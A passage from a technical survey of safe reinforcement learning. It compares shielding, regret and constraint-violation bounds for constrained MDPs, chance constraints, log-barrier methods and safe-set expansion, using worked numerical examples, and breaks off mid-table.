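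The horizon had an even larger effect in an environment where the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, a failure that more data would not have corrected. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes.

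Worst-case estimates did not always lead to safer policies either. In a test where one aircraft had to avoid another, the agent first found a mediocre route and collected a lot of data on it. This narrowed the ranges along the route, so it looked safer than routes with little data. The shield kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

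The method therefore doesn't firmly guarantee safety during training. The default ranges have no statistical guarantee of containing the true probabilities, and the random steps ignore the shield anyway. The researchers also tried ranges that contain the true probabilities with high confidence, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

### Continuous quantities

For continuous quantities, the fixpoint algorithm requires *discretisation*, which means dividing each quantity into intervals and treating each interval as one state. The guarantee holds only if the model includes every move possible from any point in an interval.

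Suppose the designer divides the water level into intervals of 5 litres. If the agent opens the valve at 86 litres, the tank can reach at most 92 before the valve may close again. But the model records only that the level is between 85 and 90. From the top of that interval, one second of inflow can raise the level into the next interval, 90 to 95. In the model, the level could then be anywhere in that interval, so the next second can raise it into the interval from 95 to 100, and the third can make the tank overflow. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve from 85 litres upwards, although opening it is safe up to 93.

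Intervals of 1 litre remove this loss in the tank example, but the model then has five times as many states. The number of states grows quickly when a model tracks several quantities. A car described by four numbers, each divided into 100 intervals, has 100 million states. Waga and colleagues also used a discretised observation for their shields, even in tasks where the agent learned from camera images.

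Proofs like those of Fulton and Platzer avoid the intervals. According to Pranger and Könighofer, later work has extended shield synthesis to rules about infinite and continuous domains.

### Too many states

The most effective way to shrink a model is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In the Pac-Man test by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the full game had up to about 1.2 trillion states, because there were up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of the player and the ghost. Coins cannot hurt the player, so the shield's model needed only the positions and directions of the player and the ghost, which gave 4,624 states. A claim that shielding can handle billions of states is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether those states belong to the environment or to the model that the algorithm solved.

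Abstraction helps less when most of the state affects safety. With ten ghosts, every ghost's position would matter, and the number of combinations would grow with each one. Pranger and Könighofer say that their software, Tempest, currently lists states one by one, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states with one expression. For problems with several agents, they cite work that computes separate shields, each based on assumptions about the other agents.

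The shield can also avoid solving the whole model by analysing only the states the agent might reach soon, but it can then miss dangers further ahead. Tappler and colleagues describe an earlier method that checks upcoming actions in the time between two decisions, instead of computing everything before training. Giacobbe and colleagues (2021) applied a limited look-ahead to 31 Atari games, using an emulator as the model. A designer can instead check only whether a backup policy can still bring the agent to safety.

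### The modelling work that remains

Until recently, even a designer with a good model had to write a lot of code to use it in training. Tempest ran from the command line, and users had to read its table of results into their own training program. Pranger and Könighofer released a Python library in June 2026 that computes the shield and applies it during training, once the user supplies a model, a safety rule and a risk threshold.

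For the grid worlds in MiniGridSafe, the library also generates the model. The user doesn't need a translation function either, because the model and the environment come from the same definition. For other environments, the user still has to write the model in a specialised language, decide which details matter for safety, and map observations to states. Pranger and Könighofer plan to generate models automatically for more simulators, including one for robotics. This would save a lot of work, but someone would still have to check that the simulator includes hazards such as the slippery landing.

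## How many interactions does safe improvement cost?

To reach the same guaranteed accuracy, an agent that keeps to its cost limit in every episode may need about (H / (τ − c0))² times as many episodes as an agent allowed to exceed the limit. Here H is the number of steps per episode and τ − c0 is the safety margin. With ten-step episodes and a margin of 1, the factor is 100. This factor compares worst-case guarantees, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

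### The bounds side by side

The table below compares five algorithms for a constrained MDP with S states and A actions over K episodes. OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues, 2020) explores without a baseline. C-UCRL, OptPess-LP and DOPE each start from a safe baseline policy. OptPess-PrimalDual is given the expected cost c0 of some policy, but not the policy itself. The first four rows follow a comparison by Liu and colleagues (2021), and the last comes from *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021).

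| Algorithm | Regret | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H² √(S³AK) | H² √(S³AK) |
| C-UCRL | T^(3/4) over T steps | 0 |
| OptPess-LP | H³ √(S³AK) / (τ − c0) | 0 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | H³ √(S³AK) / (τ − c0) | a constant that doesn't depend on K |
| DOPE | H³ S √(AK) / (τ − c0) | 0 |

The entries omit constant factors, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. Entries of zero refer to expected cost and hold with high probability.

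The C-UCRL row covers an easier problem, because the algorithm already knows the transition probabilities and learns only the rewards and costs. For the OptCMDP row, Bura and colleagues quote a bound that is lower by a factor of √S. The original bound depends on the number of possible transitions, which Liu and colleagues replaced with its maximum value.

### What each factor means

The factor √K comes from averaging. The error in an average of n observations shrinks as about 1/√n, so the loss in episode k is roughly proportional to 1/√k, and the total over K episodes is roughly proportional to √K. Running four times as many episodes therefore doubles the total regret but halves the average regret per episode. With C-UCRL's exponent of 3/4, halving the average takes 16 times as many steps.

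S and A appear because more states and actions give the agent more combinations to try. H is raised to a higher power because a longer episode has more reward to lose, and because an error in the model affects the predictions for all later steps.

The division by τ − c0 comes from pessimism about costs. The best safe policy often has an expected cost of exactly τ. Until the agent has enough data, it adds a penalty e for uncertainty, so this policy appears to cost τ + e and the agent can't use it. But the agent could follow the best policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise. If we ignore uncertainty about the baseline, this mixture stays within the limit when

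(1 − α) · c0 + α · (τ + e) ≤ τ, or equivalently α ≤ (τ − c0) / (τ − c0 + e).

In the vacuum cleaner example, τ was 0.05 and c0 was 0.01, so a penalty of e = 0.01 allows α = 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. If the baseline's cost were 0.04, the margin would shrink to 0.01 and α to 50%. The rest of the time, the robot follows the baseline and may lose up to H units of reward per episode. For a small e, the expected loss is at most about H · e / (τ − c0). An error in the cost estimate can therefore cause a loss of reward H / (τ − c0) times as large. OptPess-LP's regret bound exceeds OptCMDP's by exactly this factor. The proofs use the mixture only to show that a policy at least this good is available, and the algorithms don't have to play it.

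Average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of K, so matching the same average takes this factor squared times as many episodes. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the margin is 1, and all omitted constants and logarithms are set to 1. An agent can lose at most 10 units of reward per episode, so a regret bound is informative only once it falls below 10K. OptCMDP's bound does so after 400,000 episodes, DOPE's after 4 million and OptPess-LP's after 40 million. With the smaller regret bound that Bura and colleagues quote for OptCMDP, its figure would be 40,000, a hundredth of DOPE's. Halving the margin quadruples the figures for DOPE and OptPess-LP.

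The margin also determines how long the agent must play the baseline until its estimates are good enough to show that another policy is safe. For DOPE, this takes on the order of S²AH⁴ / (τ − c0)² episodes, which is also 4 million in the example. Regret grows by the same amount in each of these episodes, since the agent doesn't improve.

A constant bound on total violation can still be large. The bound for OptPess-PrimalDual contains a term of order H⁵S³A / (τ − c0)², which is 400 million in the example. No episode can exceed the limit by as much as 10 units, so the agent could incur the maximum possible cost in each of its first 40 million episodes without violating the guarantee.

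### How to count violations

The violation figures in the table use different measures. The bound for OptPess-PrimalDual applies to a net sum, in which a cautious episode can cancel an unsafe one, while the bound for OptCMDP applies to the sum of the excesses alone. So a constant bound on the first measure is not necessarily better than a √K bound on the second.

Suppose two agents each play four episodes under the limit τ = 0.05:

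| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in episode 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Expected cost in episode 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost in episode 3 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost in episode 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Net violation | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sum of the excesses only | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe episodes | 2 | 1 |

Agent A's costs add up to 0.18, which is less than 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so its net violation is zero and it is the safer agent by this measure. But it exceeded the limit twice, and by more than agent B did. If we count only the excesses, agent B's total is one fifth of agent A's. Neither agent meets the standard of OptPess-LP and DOPE, which allows no unsafe policies.

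Agent A's pattern is typical of *primal-dual* algorithms, which penalize cost, increasing the penalty weight when the current policy exceeds the cost limit and decreasing it when the policy is below the limit. The policy can then move back and forth across the limit indefinitely. According to Müller and colleagues, all earlier guarantees for efficient primal-dual algorithms used the net sum, even though many modern safe learning methods with neural networks follow this scheme.

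"Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs" (2024) proved the first bound for an efficient primal-dual algorithm that counts every constraint violation, without letting safer episodes offset it. The algorithm needs no safe baseline policy. To dampen oscillations during learning, it rewards randomness in the policy and adds a term that keeps the penalty weight from growing too large. Over K episodes, both its regret and its total constraint violation grow at most on the order of K^0.93, so the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than any fixed amount tends to zero.

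But with an exponent of 0.93, halving the guaranteed average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with only four times as many under a √K bound. Algorithms that solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) before each episode, such as OptCMDP, already achieve √K by the stricter measure. They become impractical in large problems, which is why primal-dual methods are popular despite their weaker guarantee.

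Müller and colleagues also compared their algorithm with the ordinary version on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high reward tended to come with high cost. The ordinary version kept violating the limit throughout the run, and a larger learning rate made it swing faster but didn't make the swings smaller. The ordinary version still did better by the net measure, but the new algorithm did better when only excesses counted, because its swings died down. Müller and colleagues didn't run the new algorithm with the settings from the proof, because the benefit would then have taken many more episodes to appear.

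### A safe final policy and safe learning

In February 2026, a different Liu and colleagues proved bounds on sample complexity for an agent that learns from its own episodes. Sample complexity concerns only the returned policy. The bounds depend on the *feasibility margin* ζ, the gap between τ and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. This margin is at least as large as the baseline's safety margin, since no baseline can be safer than the safest policy.

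| Requirement on the final policy | Episodes needed | Lower bound it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Cost may exceed the limit by up to ε | SAH³ / ε² | learning without any cost limit |
| Cost may not exceed the limit | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) | learning under a cost limit with a simulator |

A lower bound is the minimum number of episodes that any algorithm needs in the worst case. The first row therefore means that a cost limit makes learning no harder, up to constant and logarithmic factors, if a small violation is acceptable. The lower bound in the second row comes from an easier setting, where the agent can simulate any action in any state. It also applies to learning from ordinary episodes, because a simulator can generate those episodes, and so any algorithm that beat the bound with them could also beat it with a simulator.

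*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) gives bounds of the same form for learning from a simulator. These bounds count individual simulated steps, and the effective length of the agent's planning horizon replaces H. The similarity means that learning from real episodes is not fundamentally slower than learning from a simulator. But accidents in a simulator hurt nobody, while the same number of real trials can cause harm.

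For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 2, the first formula gives 4 million episodes and the second gives 100 million, which is H²/ζ² = 25 times as many. To keep the final policy within the limit, the algorithm uses a slightly lower one, τ − Δ. By the same mixing argument as before, this can lower the reward by up to ΔH/ζ. That loss stays below ε only if Δ is no larger than εζ/H, so the algorithm has to estimate costs H/ζ times as precisely. Since precision grows only with the square root of the data, it needs H²/ζ² times as many episodes.

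The algorithm doesn't start from a baseline policy, and the bounds on violation during learning apply only to the net sum. Under the relaxed requirement, that sum can reach ε times the number of episodes, which is 400,000 in the example. Under the strict requirement, the net sum is zero by the end, but the algorithm may still have run many unsafe policies before then.

The policy it returns is a mixture of all the policies it played, with one picked at random for each run. If agent A returned such a mixture after its four episodes, the expected cost would be 0.18 / 4 = 0.045. This meets the limit of 0.05, although half the time the agent would follow a policy that breaks it. Agent B's mixture would have an expected cost of 0.0525 and fail, although three of its four policies are safe. So a final policy with "zero violation" can still include unsafe policies, as long as the average cost is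 within the limit.

### Does safe exploration add almost nothing?

Huang and colleagues claim that safe exploration requires almost no extra interactions if the agent knows a safe baseline policy and there is no reward to collect yet. In the first phase of their method, SWEET, the agent explores without a reward signal and stays within the safety limit in every episode. In the second, it is given a reward and computes a policy from its model without further interactions. This is useful when many rewards may be of interest, for example when a mobile network operator wants to balance several performance measures.

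If the cost limit applies only during exploration, the number of episodes is at most of the order

(HS²A / ζ²) · (1/ε² + 1/(τ − c0)²).

SWEET scales rewards and costs so that each adds up to at most 1 per episode. Without a cost limit, its sample complexity bound becomes HS²A / ε², which matches the best earlier bound for exploration without rewards.

The baseline's margin appears only in the second term, which doesn't depend on ε. If the vacuum cleaner has τ = 0.05 and c0 = 0.01, and the required accuracy is ε = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 10,000 and the second is 625. The baseline's margin therefore adds only about 6%, and this percentage shrinks as ε decreases.

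But the formula also divides the whole bound by ζ². The safest policy leaves the robot on its dock and has zero safety cost, so ζ = 0.05 and the bound is 400 times as high as with ζ = 1. If the final policy must also meet a limit with the same feasibility margin, the first term increases by another factor of 400. "Nearly no additional sample complexity" is therefore correct if we treat ζ as a constant and consider only how the bound grows with accuracy, but for a tight limit, the number of episodes in the guarantee can be hundreds of times larger.

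This result is compatible with the margin penalty in the regret bounds. Regret increases with 1/(τ − c0) because pessimism can make the agent give up reward in every episode. SWEET's exploration phase has no reward to give up, so playing the baseline only takes time. The baseline's margin determines how accurate the model must be before the agent can try another policy, and this required accuracy doesn't depend on the accuracy of the final policy. After that, the bound depends on ζ instead, presumably because the agent can then find policies safer than the baseline.

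The claim is weaker for SWEET's second version, which handles large state spaces whose transition probabilities have a simple hidden structure. There, the ε term also depends on the baseline's margin, scaling as 1/(τ − c0)². The agent explores partly by taking random actions at two consecutive steps, each with a probability of one sixth of the margin, so halving the margin quarters the chance that both actions are random.

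### What happened in DOPE's experiments

Bura and colleagues tested whether the bounds predict actual behaviour in two environments. In the first, three states form a circle, and at each of six steps the agent either moves to the next state or stays. Staying incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost per episode may be at most 3. In the second, a device streams media from a wireless base station. At each of ten steps, it can use a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The device must keep its buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average.

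The baseline was the best policy under a limit only 20% as high as the real one. The results are averages over 20 runs, and the tests also included AlwaysSafe, a heuristic method that works only in the first environment.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | soon grew like √K | many |
| AlwaysSafe | did not reach √K growth during the test | none |
| OptPess-LP | grew linearly for a long time | none |
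| DOPE | grew linearly at first, then like √K | none |

OptPess-LP kept playing its baseline for long periods because its penalty for uncertain costs was so large that almost no other policy passed the safety check. Without new data, the penalty shrank slowly. DOPE also penalises uncertain costs, but it assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, so new policies pass the safety check sooner. In the streaming environment, DOPE's regret was already growing as √K while OptPess-LP was still losing about the same amount in every episode.

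This difference is much larger than their bounds suggest. The bounds differ by a factor of √S, which is only about 1.7 with three states. However, Bura and colleagues ran each algorithm with the penalties from its original formulation, so OptPess-LP might do better with smaller, tuned penalties, though without the same guarantee.

DOPE also has a long opening phase of baseline episodes, even on problems that are tiny by the standards of robotics. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its formula gives about 4,000 episodes for the circle and 550,000 for the streaming task, which has 21 possible buffer levels.

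In the experiments, less conservative baselines led to slightly lower regret, even though their smaller margin gives them a worse regret bound. This is probably because they earn more reward while the agent is still playing them. Of two safe baselines, the one with the larger margin is therefore not automatically the better choice.

### Large state spaces

All the bounds in the first table except C-UCRL's grow explicitly with the number of states, so they are of little use for a robot with a camera. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that depends instead on the number of features, d. It assumes that these features are known numbers describing each state-action pair, and that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of them.

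Their algorithm meets the limit on expected cost in every episode with high probability, and its regret is at most of order √(d⁵H⁸K) / (τ − c0). It plays the baseline in only about d³H⁴ / (τ − c0)² episodes, times a logarithm of K. Neither these bounds nor the computation time depends on the number of states. The best earlier algorithm for this setting allowed violations of order √K, and its computation grew like K^H, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps.

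Other work on linear models had achieved safe learning with lower regret, of order √(d³H⁴K) / (τ − c0), but only for constraints that apply at every step. Kitamura and colleagues consider such constraints too strict for many tasks. For example, a drone may use a lot of energy for a moment, as long as it doesn't drain its battery over the whole flight.

The new bound is still far from practical. With d = 10, H = 10 and a margin of 1, it is informative only after about 100 billion episodes, even ignoring constants. The guarantee also requires the linear model to be correct, covers only one constraint, and assumes the agent knows the reward and cost functions.

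Nobody has shown that the division by the baseline's margin is necessary. In the simplest case, with one step per episode, the known lower bound is the larger of √(AK) and 1/(τ − c0)². The margin doesn't multiply √K there, and Kitamura and colleagues describe it as an open question whether an algorithm can avoid the division in general. The lower bound for a strictly safe final policy suggests that some margin has to remain. An agent that never exceeds the limit could return a mixture of all the policies it played, which would meet the strict requirement, so it can't learn faster than that bound allows. But the bound depends on ζ, the margin of the safest possible policy. An algorithm might therefore still avoid the extra interactions caused by starting from a baseline close to the limit, if much safer policies exist and it can find them early.

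## When does a safe baseline policy fail, and what are the alternatives?

A safe baseline policy protects the agent only if its expected cost is below the limit, and it helps the agent learn only if that cost is far enough below. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average cost, so accidents can still happen. Some alternatives limit the probability of a bad episode or search for a safe policy first. Others avoid keeping a count for every state and action, or start from a set of states known to be safe.

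### The baseline's cost was measured elsewhere

Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner measured a cost of c0 = 0.01 for its usual route, and the limit is τ = 0.05. The robot then moves to a house with smoother floors. OptPess-LP, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, plays the baseline until a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's own cost falls below (τ + c0) / 2, which is 0.03 here. With high probability this estimate never drops below the true cost, so the result depends on what the route costs in the new house:

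| True cost of the route | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | starts to learn once it has enough data |
| 0.04 | repeats the route forever, although it is safe |
| 0.06 | repeats the route forever and breaks the limit every time |

Li, Shu and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give another algorithm that starts from a safe baseline policy. It can exceed the cost limit τ if c0, the assumed cost of the baseline, is too low. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the baseline and a new policy. If the new policy could plausibly cost as much as x, and x is above τ, the agent plays the baseline with probability (x − τ) / (x − c0). For x = 0.15, τ = 0.05 and c0 = 0.01, this is about 71%. But if the baseline really costs 0.04 and the new policy 0.15, the expected cost is 0.71 × 0.04 + 0.29 × 0.15, or about 0.07, which is above the limit even though the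 baseline alone would stay within it.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues have the agent repeat the baseline until its measured average cost is clearly below the limit, then use a cautious upper estimate in place of c0. The number of episodes this takes grows with 1/(τ − c0)². If an episode can cost at most 1, the designer plans 10 million episodes, and the confidence level is 95%, their formula gives up to about 100,000 episodes of measurement for a margin of 0.04 and 1.6 million for a margin of 0.01. The agent follows only the baseline meanwhile, so the measurement is as safe as the baseline. If the baseline is unsafe, the stopping condition will almost certainly never be met, and the agent will keep repeating the unsafe baseline. A sensible designer would add a rule that halts the robot when the measured cost is too high.

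### The margin is small, or the baseline sees too little

A small margin also slows later learning. Halving it quadruples the number of episodes required by the guarantees for DOPE and OptPess-LP. For Li and colleagues' algorithm, halving the margin multiplies the episodes needed for the same guaranteed accuracy by 16, because the error bound contains the factor 1/(τ − c0)² and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

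The designer could switch to a more cautious baseline. For example, a robot that stays on its dock has the largest possible safety margin, but it collects no data about the rest of the house, so all the learning must come from exploration.

That exploration can be extremely slow. OptPess-LP adds a penalty of (1 + HS)√Z, where Z is a logarithmic term, to the estimated cost of any state-action pair it has never tried. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 530, although no single step can cost more than 1. With a margin of 0.04, a policy may include one untried action in at most about one episode in 13,000, even if the agent knows everything else perfectly.

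Li and colleagues cap the pessimistic cost at the largest total possible in an episode. If that total is 1, the agent can play an entirely unknown policy in 4% of episodes, the same share as in the simple random method for the two houses. Much of OptPess-LP's slowness therefore comes from its generous penalties rather than the safety requirement.

### The environment changes

Both algorithms pool observations from all earlier episodes. In the model of Liu and colleagues, transition probabilities may differ from one step of an episode to the next, but the probabilities at each step must be the same in every episode. If somebody polishes the floor halfway through training, the old data become misleading.

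Suppose the robot fell in 1% of its first 10,000 episodes and now falls in 10%. Its overall fall rate reaches 5% only after another 8,000 episodes, with about 800 falls. Penalties for uncertainty would make the agent react sooner, but they shrink as data accumulate, so an agent with a long history reacts most slowly. Discarding old data would help it notice the change, but would also keep its estimates uncertain, so it would have to fall back more often on the baseline, which the change may also have made unsafe.

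### Why a cost limit cannot enforce "never"

The theorems behind OptPess-LP and DOPE require a *strictly* safe baseline, with c0 < τ. To forbid falls completely, the designer has to set τ = 0. Costs in this model lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no baseline can have c0 < 0. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies the limit, but c0 = τ = 0 leaves no margin, so the regret bound divides by zero.

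Redefining the costs doesn't help. If the designer subtracts 1 from the cost of every step, the limit and the lowest possible cost both decrease by H, and the margin is still zero. A tiny positive limit such as τ = 0.001 satisfies the theorem's conditions, but it permits a fall in one in 1,000 episodes.

Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can be irreversibly damaged if it exceeds its maximum torque even once. They note that a constrained MDP can represent this rule by sending every violation to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. But if the penalty is 100 and the limit on the expected penalty is 0.05, a policy may still fail with probability 0.0005. A larger penalty makes failure rarer but doesn't rule it out. If a violation must never happen, the designer needs a worst-case shield.

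### What an expected cost allows in one episode

A limit on expected cost also does little to limit the cost of a single episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the limit τ is 3. One policy has a cost of exactly 3 in every episode. Another has a cost of 0 in 97% of episodes and 100 in the other 3%. Both have an expected cost of 3, so both are allowed.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an expensive episode instead. The designer chooses a budget b and a probability p and requires

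P(total cost > b) ≤ p.

With b = 10 and p = 0.01, only the first policy satisfies the constraint. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies how much data an agent needs to learn under such a constraint. Its model has no fixed final step, and later costs count for less.

The difficulty is that the probability depends on the whole course of an episode. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state, which allows a backward calculation similar to the one for a probabilistic shield. Suppose the robot has three narrow corridors ahead, bumps into a wall with probability 0.1 in each, and may bump once. Let q(b, n) be the probability of going over budget with b bumps left and n corridors to go. If the robot has no bumps left and two corridors to go, q(0, 2) = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With one bump left and two corridors to go, it goes over budget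 only if it bumps in both, so q(1, 2) = 0.01. Then

q(1, 3) = 0.1 × q(0, 2) + 0.9 × q(1, 2) = 0.019 + 0.009 = 0.028.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi estimate them from samples and use the worst values consistent with the data at every step. They also round costs up and the starting budget down. The result, which they call a *certificate*, is an upper bound on the true probability of going over budget. They can use the same samples to certify every policy the planner considers, so the agent doesn't need fresh data for each one.

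The number of samples required is of order

SA · (L³/ε² + L/ρ²),

where L is the effective number of steps that count. The margin ρ is the amount by which the policy used for comparison stays below p. The first term is the usual price of learning a good policy, and the second is the price of confirming that it meets the chance constraint. With 10 states, 4 actions, L = 10, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the two terms are equal and the total is 8 million samples. With ρ = 0.001 it is about 400 million. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm cannot avoid the second term.

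The method was tested on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points and a battery that the agent could charge, discharge or leave idle. The probability that the discounted total overload of the lines exceeded 0.3 had to be at most 15%. The comparison method limited the expected value of that total to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, which is strict enough to guarantee the same chance constraint by Markov's inequality.

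With 1,500 samples of every action in every state, the chance-constraint method produced a policy in 59 of 60 runs. With 5,000, it found the best allowed policy in all 60, with a return of 4.464. The expected-cost method produced no policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even with a million its average return was only 4.455. The returns differ by only about 0.2%, so the chance-constraint method's main benefit here was needing less data. The comparison also favours that method, because Markov's inequality only crudely converts one kind of limit into the other.

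For safe exploration, the larger problem is that the method needs a simulator, or some other way to try any action in any state as often as needed. The theorem covers only the policy the method returns, and nothing limits the harm done while collecting samples. The method also assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a planner can solve the remaining optimisation problem, which may be hard. Lu and Yi's second algorithm learns from ordinary episodes and tests the final policy on fresh ones, but it may end without an approved policy, and the test episodes can be unsafe.

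### When nobody knows a safe policy

Li and colleagues also give a version of their algorithm for agents that know neither a safe policy nor its cost. The agent first spends some episodes looking for a safe policy. With a single cost limit, it ignores the reward and learns to minimize the cost. With several limits, a second learning algorithm keeps shifting weight towards the limits the agent is currently breaking, so that it can't satisfy one by neglecting another.

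After each episode, the agent updates a running total of how far observed costs have fallen below the limit. Once it has found cautious behaviour, this total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the uncertainty about it grows only with the square root of that number. The search ends when the total is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The agent then uses a random choice among all the policies it has played as its safe baseline, and begins ordinary learning with a cautious estimate of that baseline's cost.

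Any episode during the search may be unsafe. If the search takes t episodes and each can exceed the limit by at most H, the total violation is at most H · t. With high probability, every policy after the search meets the limit. For one limit, the search takes on the order of H⁴S²A / ζ² episodes, where ζ is the margin by which the safest possible policy meets the limit. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps per episode and ζ = 2, this gives a million episodes and a total violation of up to 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

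This result is still stronger than the one for OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires the cost of some safe policy as an input and bounds only the net violation. Li and colleagues count the excesses without letting episodes under the limit offset them. But the baseline the agent finds is a mixture that includes its earliest attempts, so some later episodes may still follow a bad policy. And if no strictly safe policy exists, the search is not guaranteed to end successfully.

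### Log-barrier methods for large problems

Except for Lu and Yi's second algorithm, the algorithms described so far in this section keep a count for every state and action, which is impractical in large problems. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) instead use a *policy gradient* method in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*. The policy is a formula or neural network with adjustable numbers θ, and the agent repeatedly changes θ slightly in the direction that seems to increase reward.

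To keep the agent away from the limit, they add a *log barrier* to the reward. For one cost limit, the agent maximises

B(θ) = R(θ) + κ · log(τ − C(θ)),

where R and C are the expected reward and cost, and κ is a small positive number. As the cost approaches τ, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. Each update is

θ_new = θ + α · [∇R(θ) − κ · ∇C(θ) / (τ − C(θ))].

Here ∇ denotes the direction of steepest increase and α is the step size. The second term pushes the agent back more strongly as it gets closer to the limit.

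Suppose the robot can collect one more unit of dust for each extra 0.01 of expected cost, with a cost limit of τ = 0.05 and a barrier weight of κ = 0.5. The reward then rises by 100 per unit of cost. At a cost of 0.01, the barrier penalty rises by only 0.5 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 12.5 per unit of cost, so the robot takes more risk. At a cost of 0.048, the penalty rises by 250 per unit, so the robot takes less risk. The two rates are equal at 0.045, where the robot collects half a unit of dust less than it would under the best safe policy. A smaller κ reduces this loss but takes the robot closer to the limit.

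A large step could still jump over the barrier, so Ni and Kamgarpour calculate α from a pessimistic estimate of the remaining margin, which shortens the steps near the limit. The agent also needs more precise estimates there. For the same accuracy and κ, halving the distance to the limit takes 16 times as many episodes per update.

With high probability, every policy the agent plays meets the limit on expected cost. To get within ε of the best policy, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, if the chosen type of policy is flexible enough. The best comparable method cited needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ but guarantees only zero average violation over training. For ε = 0.1, keeping every policy safe therefore multiplies the sample bound by 100.

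The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it can still be large. For one cost limit and an effective horizon of ten steps, it contains a factor of 10²². The proof also requires that the policy keep some randomness and that, near the limit, some change to θ always lowers the cost. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method only on a small grid world. Two competing algorithms also stayed safe there, but only with hand-tuned step sizes. Outside a simulator, that tuning could itself exceed the cost limit.

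The method still needs a baseline, since the first θ must be strictly safe. It also can't enforce a rule that something must never happen, because that requires τ = 0, and then τ − C(θ) is never positive and its logarithm is undefined.

### Growing a set of safe states

Another approach starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that the agent doesn't know which other states and actions are safe, but that safety varies smoothly between similar ones. The agent can therefore use an observation of one to estimate the safety of others like it.

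Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 3 degrees per metre. If it measures 10 degrees where it stands, everything within 5 metres is safe. It can drive 4 metres, measure again and extend the safe area from there. Turchetta and colleagues replace the fixed rate of change with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value for each unvisited place and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the measurements. The rover may enter a place once the model predicts with enough confidence that it is safe.

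SafeMDP also checks that the agent can get out of any state it enters, which addresses the same danger as Moldovan and Abbeel's return policies. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the algorithm explores everything it can reach safely without breaking the safety constraint, and they demonstrate it with a simulated rover on digital terrain models. If a steep ridge separates two flat valleys, a rover that starts in one will never explore the other.

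The guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption. A floor is level up to the top step, so the robot vacuum cleaner could measure a slope of zero a hundred times and then drive off the edge. A sensor that measured the distance to the nearest drop would solve this, because that distance changes gradually. The designer has to choose a quantity that gives advance warning of the danger, which again requires prior knowledge.

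*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) applies a similar idea to continuous control. Its algorithm starts with a policy that works only near a target, such as one that can balance a pole if it leans by less than 5 degrees. The states from which a policy always returns to the target form its *region of attraction*. The algorithm finds such a region using a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number, much like an energy. If the policy lowers this number at every step from all states below a certain level, the system can't leave that set of states.

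The agent then tries informative actions that won't take it outside the region. The measurements improve its model of the dynamics, which lets it find a policy with a larger region. With high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one, so the agent errs on the side of caution. But the algorithm has to check the condition at points on a grid, which takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables. Ni and Kamgarpour add that such methods don't guarantee how good the learned policy will be.

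### Improving a policy from logged data alone

In *safe policy improvement*, an agent avoids unsafe exploration by computing a new policy using a fixed set of records from a baseline policy, without interacting with the environment. The aim is a policy that performs at least as well as the baseline with high probability. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) traces this aim to work by Thomas in 2015.

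The danger is that an action can look excellent because of a few lucky records. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, deal with this by copying the baseline wherever data are scarce. Suppose the robot has three possible actions in the hallway, and the designer trusts an estimate only if it rests on at least 50 records:

| Action | Records | Estimated reward | Baseline probability | New probability |
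|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
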